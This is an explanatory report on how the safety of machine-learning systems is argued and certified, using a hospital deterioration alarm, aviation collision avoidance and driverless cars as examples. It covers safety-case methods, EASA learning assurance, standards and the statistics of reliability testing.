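2. **Hazardous scenarios.** Examine how the alarm and the ward interact, for instance when a low score reassures a nurse about a patient who is getting worse.
3. **Safe operating concept.** Set limits on operation, such as the four-hour maximum age for blood pressure and breathing readings.
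4. **Safety requirements.** Divide those limits among the parts. The record system must put a time on each reading, and the screen must replace an outdated score with a warning.
5. **Design.** Justify the chosen design at each level of detail.
6. **Hazardous failures.** Look for dangers that the design itself introduces, such as a wrong clock that makes old readings seem fresh.
7. **Operation outside the context.** Show that the system can recognise when it has left its approved conditions and move to a safer state.
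8. **Verification.** Test the parts and the whole against the requirements.

A plain accuracy test has no equivalent of the seventh stage. The second hospital in the earlier example had already met part of this stage with its blank screen and switch to hourly rounds. It would also need a plan for a 15-year-old who is placed in an adult bed because the children's ward is full, since the alarm would keep producing scores that look normal.

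SACE covers more of the hospital than AMLAS does. The University of York gives the example of a healthcare tool that joins a pathway with many clinical staff and care options, and SACE requires engineers to consider how the tool interacts with them. But Hawkins and colleagues leave out safety management once the system is in use, which on the ward would include training new nurses and reviewing staffing each winter. They also take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, along with the legal and ethical judgements behind it.

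The BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) has a place for those judgements. Its top-level claim is ethical and states that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. A SACE argument about the system supports this claim, and an AMLAS argument about the model supports the SACE argument. For a general-purpose model, a separate kind of argument about its capabilities replaces or supports the AMLAS argument.

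Suppose the alarm flags 85% of deteriorating patients overall but only 60% of those with chronic lung disease, whose breathing is often fast anyway. In AMLAS, this is a weakness in the data or the model. In SACE, it is a hazardous scenario, and those patients may need closer observation. In the ethical argument, the hospital has to say whether lung patients may bear more risk so that others get help sooner. Habli and colleagues include a claim that no group bears risk without any benefit.

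Habli and colleagues also expect the safety case to address staffing levels, over-reliance on AI and a culture in which people are afraid to disagree with it. If a junior nurse cannot overrule a low score, this reduces her autonomy and weakens a safeguard that the system argument depends on. Of the three methods, BIG therefore covers the adopting organisation most fully, but it is the least developed. Its parts are templates that someone at the hospital would have to fill in. They acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements, and they call for case studies on real systems.

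### When the argument is tidier than the evidence

A safety case diagram can be drawn correctly and still be wrong about whether the system is safe. The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they look for evidence that supports each claim, and reviewers who see a complete diagram may stop asking questions. Habli and colleagues accept that safety cases can decline into paperwork, as a review found after the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft. They also accept that organisations adopt safety cases more because they look sensible than because anyone has proved their worth.

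In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards of assurance. They report that the trouble in modern aircraft accidents has come from safety requirements that did not deal with every hazard, never from a failure to verify that a system met its requirements. In an AMLAS case, the assumption that the requirements deal with every hazard is in the oval at the top, where a reader who goes straight to the test results will probably miss it.

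Assurance 2.0 is a stricter way to build and examine a safety case. Its central tool is the defeater, a written reason why some part of the argument could be wrong. The team must either refute each defeater with an argument or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that later reviewers can see which doubts the team has already considered.

One possible defeater for the alarm's safety case is that the model has learned the misleading lactate pattern described earlier, so its good results will not carry over to a new hospital. Testing it on this hospital's own records could refute that. Another is that nurses will respond more slowly after months of false alarms. A two-week trial is too short to refute this, so the hospital must either run a longer one or accept the risk and name a manager to monitor response times. A third is that the agency nurse on tonight's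 shift has never used the alarm, in which case the hospital would probably need to change the rota.

Assurance 2.0 also has rules for the reasoning. The supporting claims should together guarantee the claim above them, and any extra condition needed for that guarantee becomes a separate claim. For the alarm, one such condition is that the nurses used the same threshold as the verification test.

For evidence, the team separates what it measured from what it wants to conclude. "The alarm flagged 425 of 500 patients in the test" is a measured claim, and "it will flag at least 80% on our ward" is the useful one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest weighing the evidence *E* for a useful claim *C* with formulas such as

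log [ P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) ],

which compares how likely the result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose the 500 records came from the developer's partner hospitals, and an assessor puts the two probabilities at 0.9 and 0.6. The second is high because a model that had learned those hospitals' habits would do well there and could still fail here. The ratio is only 1.5, so someone who began undecided, at 50%, should move to 60%. If the records came from the hospital's own wards, the second probability might be 0.05. The ratio would then be 18, and the same person should move to about 95%. The test report would show 85% in both cases.

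These probabilities are judgements, so a biased team can bias them. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case that no credible new information would overturn, but a team searching for defeaters can only test its case against information it can imagine. A developer's own staff also have little incentive to imagine the worst, so it is important to have independent reviewers and what Bloomfield and Rushby call counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. Still, a list of defeaters helps an assessor judge how thoroughly the team searched, which a finished diagram does not. If a case for a ward alarm has no defeater about tired nurses, the assessor has good reason to think the search was not thorough.

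Learned components struggle to meet the stricter standard. Bloomfield and Rushby think the usual AI tests, including random testing and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, give very low confidence, because there is no accepted theory for predicting behaviour in use from test results. They advise surrounding the component with parts that engineers can check thoroughly. For example, the alarm could have a simple rule that flags any patient breathing more than 30 times a minute, whatever the model's score. Engineers could verify the rule completely, but it would add false flags and would still depend on up-to-date readings.

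### The method in 2026

Lee and colleagues describe three ways recent AI makes a traditional safety case harder to build. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training, suppliers may update a model without the owner's control, and there is often no reliable right answer to test against. Without such an answer, teams tend to argue that the AI is no worse than the people or software it replaces, even though nobody formally certified those either.

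The alarm's top claim is a comparison of this sort, which becomes harder to make once the alarm is in use. If a nurse responds to an early flag and the patient gets treatment, the patient may never deteriorate, and the flag then looks like a false alarm in the record. For a fair comparison, a hospital needs to collect its baseline before it switches the alarm on.

Lee and colleagues propose a common vocabulary of claims, arguments and evidence, because teams may mean different things by "robustness claim". They add reusable templates, including patterns for comparisons without a right answer and for models that keep changing. They also propose three linked tools: a builder that updates the case after every design change or test, a validator that government bodies or accredited third parties use to check it, and a registry that stores approved versions.

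Automatic updating would help because a safety case for last year's alarm provides little evidence about this year's. It could also make tidy but weak arguments easier to produce. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* already offers a prototype tool that creates the safety case as a team works through the stages. A validator can confirm that every field is filled in and that the evidence is authentic, but finding a good defeater still takes someone who knows how the ward runs at night. Lee and colleagues demonstrate their approach on a government system for evaluating tenders, which is a useful trial of the templates but a much more forgiving setting than a hospital ward.

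## How does aviation propose to approve AI?

Civil aviation relies less on safety cases, in which the developer chooses the argument, than on shared standards, which specify in advance what evidence a manufacturer should produce. Aviation authorities are trying to extend those standards to machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published detailed proposals, but as of early December 2026 none is in force.

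### The normal route for aircraft software

Before writing any software, engineers work out what would happen if a function failed. The severity of that failure sets the function's development assurance level. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for those with no effect on safety. The higher the level, the more evidence the manufacturer needs.

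Engineers then break the requirements for the aircraft down into requirements for each system, its software and finally individual pieces of code, with tests for each. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a reviewer can trace any requirement to the code that implements it, and any line of code back to the requirement it serves. Testers also measure how much of the code their tests run. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false, and at Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

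Suppose a program recommends a cruising altitude. In conventional software, one line of code might rule out 39,000 feet when the aircraft is too heavy, and testers would try it with a heavy aircraft and a light one. A neural network has no such line, because the same rule is spread over thousands of numerical weights. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either, because every neuron is used on every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Developers can still use the existing standards to show that the software does the arithmetic correctly, but not that the weights are right.

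### Who decides, and how bad a failure would be

EASA classifies AI by the role it leaves to the person using it. EASA (2026), a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes four levels, and EASA's earlier guidance subdivides the upper three.

| Level | Role of the AI | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with the AI, which has no link to a decision |
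| 1A and 1B | Adds to what the person perceives (1A) or helps them choose what to do (1B) | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 2A and 2B | Can choose and carry out actions, in support of the person's goal (2A) or a shared one (2B) | Oversees everything and can override the AI at any time |
| 3A and 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | Monitors remotely (3A) or is not involved (3B) |

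The hospital alarm would be at Level 1, because the nurse decides and acts. But lives can still depend on a Level 1 system's advice, so the AI level does not measure danger. EASA therefore also uses the development assurance level, and adjusts its requirements to both.

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA says it will initially reject machine-learning components that contain any Level A or B items. For models trained on unlabelled data, it will accept only Level D. Its reasons are that there is little operating experience and no agreed way yet to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

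A newer draft would let an AI qualify for an assurance level one step lower if it demonstrably makes operations safer overall and its failure would not be catastrophic, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters. The argument for this is that certification has traditionally been based on what happens when equipment fails, with no credit for accidents the equipment prevents. But the manufacturer must estimate the benefit before the system enters service, and a favourable estimate reduces the evidence the manufacturer has to produce.

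### The W-shaped process

To address the broken chain, EASA proposes learning assurance, the planned work that gives adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the resulting component performs well enough, including on new data and when its inputs vary. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

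A good example is ACAS X, an airborne collision avoidance system that tells pilots how to manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close. It takes its advice from tables that its designers calculated in advance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that these tables are too large to store easily on certified aircraft computers. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less memory, but the networks make some errors.

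The team starts with the operational domain, the conditions the whole system must work in, such as the types of aircraft and the altitudes. It then writes a more detailed domain for the network, using the quantities the network receives, such as the difference in altitude and each aircraft's climb rate. EASA calls this second domain the operational design domain, a term that carmakers use for the conditions of the whole vehicle. This domain has to include how often values occur as well as their ranges, because ranges alone do not show whether a very high climb rate ever occurs at a very high altitude. The domains partly replace traceability, because the team can show that an encounter was within the conditions it designed and tested for.

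The data requirements are much like those in AMLAS, and the domain defines what the data must cover. The collision tables are easy to label because they already contain the intended answer for every entry. But if most entries call for no manoeuvre, the network could score well on average while getting many of the urgent entries wrong.

The team trains the model on the ground and then freezes it. They record the data, settings and software versions so that an auditor can trace the delivered network back to its training run. An applicant who wants credit for the training process must also qualify the tools, which means showing that they are dependable enough for this purpose. EASA prefers evidence about the frozen model.

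The team then verifies the trained model on separate test data. It checks accuracy, stability under small changes of input, and generalisation, which is how well results carry over to new cases. EASA wants a quantified limit on generalisation error. One standard formula applies when a frozen model gets a share *e* of *n* independent test cases wrong. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, its true error rate is then no higher than

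*e* + √( ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n* ).

If a model gets 1% of 100,000 test cases wrong, its true error rate is below about 1.5% with 99% confidence. This holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, which is why a list of ranges was not enough to define the domain.

EASA's objectives set out what an applicant must demonstrate but leave the choice of tools open. A European research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), looked for practical methods for assessing generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. Assessors most need agreed methods in these areas, because without them two applicants could meet the same objective with evidence of very different strength.

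In the implementation stage, the network moves from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware, which may use less precise arithmetic. Suppose the network scores "climb" at 0.504 and "descend" at 0.496. If the aircraft's computer rounds to two decimal places, the scores are tied and the advice could change. The team must document every such conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. DO-178C covers the code from here, but Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers must test after integration to confirm that the installed network matches the trained one, because checking separate parts cannot confirm this.

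Finally, the team verifies the integrated system against the original requirements. For collision avoidance, this would include checking whether late or inaccurate position reports lead to bad advice, and whether the display shows the pilot the right instruction in time.

### What the team can prove about the compressed tables

If a table had 100 million entries, a computer checking 10,000 a second could compare the network with the whole table in under three hours. The hospital alarm's developer can't do this, because nobody has a table of correct scores.

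If the network agrees with 99.9% of the table's 100 million entries, 100,000 are still wrong, and they might be concentrated in the closest encounters. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design called Safety Net that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. A simple version would store the right answers for those 100,000 entries and check this list before using the network. The team could then prove that the system matches the table at every entry without having to understand the network's weights.

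But real encounters usually fall between the table's entries. A network can match the table at two neighbouring points and still give strange advice between them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods among the techniques under study. These methods use mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. Such a proof might show that the network never advises a climb towards an aircraft directly above, but it would not show whether the sensors report that aircraft correctly.

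A network that copies its table perfectly also copies any mistakes in it, including any wrong assumptions about how pilots respond. In 2002 two aircraft with an older collision avoidance system collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, although their system advised them to climb. The other crew descended as their system advised. Comparing a network with its table would not reveal this hazard, because it arises from how crews respond to conflicting advice.

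The networks would also face a regulatory obstacle because manufacturers usually develop collision avoidance computers to Level B, which is above EASA's initial limit for machine learning. Adding the list of exact answers would strengthen the technical argument, but under the 2024 paper an applicant may not assign a lower level to parts inside the AI component.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects instead of a general framework. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. It chose a low-criticality (Level D) function so that both sides could focus on the new kinds of evidence, and the FAA agreed on a way for Collins to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries about too much emphasis on the development process. It wants evidence about the deployed model, including its expected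 error, its sensitivity to small changes and how completely the data cover its inputs. The concern is reasonable because a well-documented process can still produce a bad network. But an assessor also needs some evidence about the process, because test results alone would not reveal that the developer had used the test data during training.

### The person in the loop

EASA warns authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. In collision avoidance, for example, pilots have about five seconds to start the manoeuvre. They can't work out in that time whether the advice is right, and hesitating may be more dangerous than following it, so they provide little protection against an error in the network.

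EASA wants applicants to define a role a person can perform. They must list everyone who will use the system, with their tasks, responsibilities and expected expertise, and describe how the work is divided. The design has to cover alerts, override, recovery and training. EASA suggests authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, since people may trust the system too much or too little.

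The explanation a person gets must also suit their job. An accident investigator may want a detailed record of the network's inputs and outputs. A pilot in the middle of a manoeuvre needs a clear instruction, and must already have learned about the system's limits in training.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It argues that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Keeping humans as the sole decision-makers would be hard to reconcile with Level 2, where the AI can act by itself under supervision, and with collision avoidance, where safety depends on pilots following the advice promptly. The association has a stronger point about responsibility, because a pilot who has no time to question the system should not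 take the blame for its errors.

At Level 3, EASA's newer draft introduces remote oversight, where a person steps in when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, where a separate technical system takes over the monitoring. Each arrangement needs its own assurance. If the system fails to raise an alert, nothing prompts the remote supervisor to look, as with the nurse who sees a falsely low score.

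EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that are not installed on aircraft. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An organisation that relies on the output for safety-related work without such a check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Suppose an airline uses AI to find corrosion in inspection photographs. If an engineer examines every photograph without seeing the tool's results, the tool may not need qualification. If the engineer examines only the photographs the tool has flagged, the airline is relying on the tool for all the others, so it cannot use the engineer's check as a reason to skip qualification.

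### What is in force

EASA published its first proposed rules in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They contain general requirements for Level 1 and Level 2 systems, which EASA wrote in response to the EU AI Act. They would also limit how critical an AI system may be at first and prohibit safety-related systems from learning in operation. EASA plans a second proposal to connect this framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 sets of rules that may need to change, from airworthiness to the licensing of air traffic controllers.

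The technical detail may come from a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, by SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE. The standard has taken longer than planned. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and aimed for publication in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December.

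| Document | Status | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 as guidance | No, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still pending in September | No |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | No, a draft of non-binding guidance |
| Second NPA | Still to come in September 2026 | No |
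| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in December 2026 | No |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) gives the dates for the two rule proposals. According to EASA (2026), the proposed Issue 3 extends the guidance to Level 3, to models that learn by trial and reward, and to AI that reasons from explicit rules.

Manufacturers don't have to wait for all of this, because EASA can already use the concept paper's objectives to set special conditions for a single project. The existing standards still apply to the rest of the system. But an applicant has to negotiate much of the evidence case by case, and the FAA may not accept what EASA agrees to.

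Once published, the joint standard should make it easier to predict what evidence approval will require, although the first issue will cover only part of the problem. The August 2025 draft covered only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service, and only Level C or below on aircraft. For some ground systems it went one level higher than EASA's 2024 paper allows, so following the standard would not by itself have secured approval. The draft also left out human factors and information security, which separate reports, also still in draft, are to address. A manufacturer could therefore follow the first issue fully and still have no evidence that a crew can use the system safely.

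### Road vehicles and industrial equipment

ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian in low sun. Like learning assurance, it covers the manufacturer's work from safety requirements through data and testing to monitoring in use, and it calls for an assurance argument. It concentrates on the AI inside the vehicle and leaves driver misuse largely to ISO 21448. It provides no way to judge whether a bus company trains its drivers properly or has enough staff to supervise driverless vehicles.

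ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers functional safety across industries. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The report discusses AI that performs a safety function, conventional safeguards around equipment that AI controls, and AI that helps engineers develop a safety function. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, but its successor, TS 22440, is meant to add them, along with guidance and worked examples.

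TR 5469 treats the degree of automation and human control as a risk factor, but these documents are mainly about the technical safety function. A chemical plant might use AI to detect a gas leak and show that the detector, alarm and shutdown valve all work. If the valve needs an operator's confirmation, the plant must also find out whether one operator can respond while dealing with another fault, and whether managers will keep a second operator on the night shift, but neither document gives it a test for this.

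## How much testing does a reliability claim need?

Manufacturers and hospitals offer test results as evidence of safety. A long run of tests without a failure rules out high failure rates, but the true rate may still be too high for the job. The lowest failure rate the tests can rule out depends mainly on how many were run.

### The zero-failure bound

In the second hospital, the alarm's screen goes blank when the laboratory link drops out. Suppose the hospital wants this function to fail no more than once in 10,000 dropouts. An engineer disconnects the link *n* times, and the screen goes blank every time. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

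(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Once this chance is 0.05 or less, the engineer can exclude a failure rate of *p* or worse at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*. To exclude a failure rate of one in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000 clean trials. An automatic test rig that takes ten seconds per trial would finish in about three and a half days.

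"95% confidence" means that a function that fails once in 10,000 times would still pass the whole test run about one time in twenty. It does not mean that the function being tested is 95% likely to be good enough, which also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe before the test.

Failures make the test longer. The engineer needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim if one fails, and about 63,000 if two fail. The aviation section's general formula for a learned model's error rate would require about 150 million test cases even if the model made no errors, because the formula has to hold for any error rate and does not reduce the number of cases for a perfect score.

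### A billion hours

The best-known reliability requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such a strict requirement is reasonable. A system that just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

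The zero-failure bound requires three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is 114 years with 10,000 copies on test, and budgets rarely allow more than ten.

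Engineers can sometimes speed up the test. A flight control system reads ten or more inputs a second, so a test that takes a tenth of a second per input runs no faster than real flight. But a system that received only one input a day could go through the same test in about 16 months. The hospital alarm's readings also arrive slowly, and a computer could replay a month of them in seconds, but nobody can speed up the nurse's responses. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back after twenty years, adds that cheap computing has made enormous simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is right.

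Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem either. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold as testers removed faults, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. The remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs and found that the last fault that needed removing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

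Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either relax the requirement to a level they can test or give up on demonstrating it by experiment. Some engineers take this as a reason to drop failure probabilities for software, while others use it to defend certification based on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the two camps disagree about which practices lead to fewer accidents, which is itself a disagreement about probabilities. They also reject the fixed limits on testing that people often attribute to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The reliability that testing can establish depends on the system, so the limit for a few lines of code that shut down a reactor is very different from the limit for an air traffic control network.

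### What prior evidence can add

Airliner software does get approved, so assessors must rely on more than tests. They also consider how carefully the developer worked, how simple the design is and what mathematical proofs exist. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with test results. The assessor assigns a starting probability to every possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as results come in. But hardly anyone can defend a complete set of starting probabilities, and an optimistic set can determine the conclusion before testing begins.

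In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the one or two beliefs they can defend. They then calculate with the most pessimistic starting probabilities that fit those beliefs. Suppose an assessor has studied the blank-screen function and believes with probability *θ* that it contains no fault at all, which Littlewood and Strigini call the probability of perfection. If there is a fault, the assessor assumes a failure rate just above the acceptable limit *p*, since tests have the most trouble exposing an unacceptable rate when it is close to the limit. After *n* clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is acceptable is at least

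*θ* / ( *θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ ).

With a limit of one failure in 10,000, the formula gives these numbers of trials:

| Initial confidence that there is no fault | Clean trials needed to reach 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 51,000 |
| 50% | about 29,000 |
| 80% | about 16,000 |
| 90% | about 7,500 |

Good prior evidence can therefore cut the testing to a quarter, which is worthwhile for the blank screen. For the billion-hour requirement, an assessor who started 90% confident would still need about 85,000 years of running without a failure, so any feasible test would barely change their confidence.

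The prior belief also has to be stronger than the claim it supports. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the pessimistic assumption puts the rate just below that limit with 90% probability and just above it with 10%. Failure-free trials are almost equally likely at either rate, so the assessor's confidence stays at about 90% however long the test runs. A single failure also disproves perfection, so a prior belief that the system might be perfect no longer helps.

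This makes the method awkward for learned models. Nobody would believe that the alarm's risk score is free of errors, because it misses some patients in every test. An assessor would instead have to defend a belief that the rate of dangerous errors is very low but not zero, and it is hard to see what would justify that belief.

Even for conventional software, the starting figure may have little evidence behind it. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a supposedly proved property turned out to be false. They also found no agreement on what reliability an engineer could claim for having followed IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed testing such assessments. Such tests are still needed. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable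 dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses showing accidents to be improbable enough to permit operation "are so often wrong".

### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. The US road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

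Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, but the mileage alone does not show that Waymo's death rate is below the national rate. Their figure applies only if there are no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, because it includes motorways and Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

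The picture is much clearer for more common outcomes. The counts below follow from the rates and reductions that Waymo published in September 2026.

| Crash outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

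Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between three crashes and 58, even though three is a small count. A 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs up to about nine, which is still about 85% below 58. A large difference in a fairly common outcome takes far fewer miles to detect than a small difference in a rare one.

The comparison could understate or overstate Waymo's safety advantage. Many human crashes go unreported, and Waymo corrects for this only in the figures for any injury, so the other two rows probably understate human crash rates. But Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger, when nobody in the car could be hurt. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by a similar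 amount. This is a fair answer, although it doesn't show how much safer a passenger is. The human benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car that beats it may not be safer than a careful driver.

Independent support comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, whose *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports and trivial incidents, and judged which of the remaining crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was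 small. IIHS could not calculate rates for any other company because none disclosed its driverless mileage.

So there is good evidence that Waymo's service causes fewer injuries on the streets where it operates. That evidence covers how the company runs the service as well as the software. Remote staff can help the cars in unusual situations, and Waymo maintains the fleet and decides where it drives. A bus company that bought the same software but employed too few remote staff could not rely on these figures.

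The evidence also arrived after the cars were on the road. Waymo uses a safety case, rather than the crash comparison, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. The standard UL 4600, first published in 2020 for autonomous products such as driverless cars, also requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but sets no number of test miles. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during use that would show if a claim in the case was wrong. For example, if the case depends on the car noticing pedestrians at a certain distance, the developer keeps checking after release that it does.

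Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. This is a serious argument against requiring hundreds of millions of test miles before release, but only if the cars are at least slightly safer than human drivers. The developer would have to show that without those miles.

### Tests that count for less than they seem

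The arithmetic so far relies on three assumptions that often fail: the trials are independent, they resemble real use, and the system stays the same.

Suppose the alarm's developer replays one day of records from 300 patients, with a score every fifteen minutes, and none of the 28,800 scores is badly wrong. The 96 scores for each patient are nearly the same test repeated. If a patient's scores tend to be all right or all wrong, the developer has in effect run 300 tests, and can exclude only an error rate above 1%. The developer could claim to have excluded a rate above about one in 10,000 only if all 28,800 scores were independent tests.

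Test results also transfer poorly between environments. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that there is no accepted way to convert a figure from one environment to another. The engineer who pulled out the network cable 30,000 times tested a clean disconnection. If the hospital's network usually slows down first and lets a few results through, the screen may never go blank, and the 30,000 successes are not evidence about that case. Waymo's figures have similar limits. None of its cities in the comparison gets much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

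Updates are a problem because the count strictly applies only to the version tested. A fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a system. If the alarm's supplier updates the model every month and the ward has 20 deteriorating patients a month, each version can be tested on only 20 cases. Even if the alarm caught all 20, that would rule out only miss rates above about 14%.

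Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few for each. This is reasonable for judging whether the service as a whole has reduced injuries, but it could hide a bad release. Suppose a new version drives 10 million miles and causes twice as many injury crashes as usual. That would add about seven crashes to a total of 183, too few to stand out in the average. A developer who wants to apply old test results to a new version therefore needs a separate argument that the change could not have made the system less safe.

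### When the nurse and the alarm miss the same patient

If no single part can be shown to be reliable enough, designers can add a second part to catch the first one's errors. Software engineers tried this by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs.

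Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ordinary testing may not reveal this. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures, and an engineer who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a second, differently built component usually makes a system safer, but think it is very difficult to show by how much.

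The nurse and the alarm are two components of the same system. Suppose, for illustration, that an improved alarm misses 5% of deteriorating patients and a nurse working without it misses 10%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of these patients, or 10 in every 2,000.

But the nurse can see that the alarm is silent. If the silence reassures her and she checks less carefully, she may miss 50% of the patients the alarm has missed. Together they then miss 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5%, or 50 in every 2,000. That is five times as many as before, although the alarm is just as accurate.

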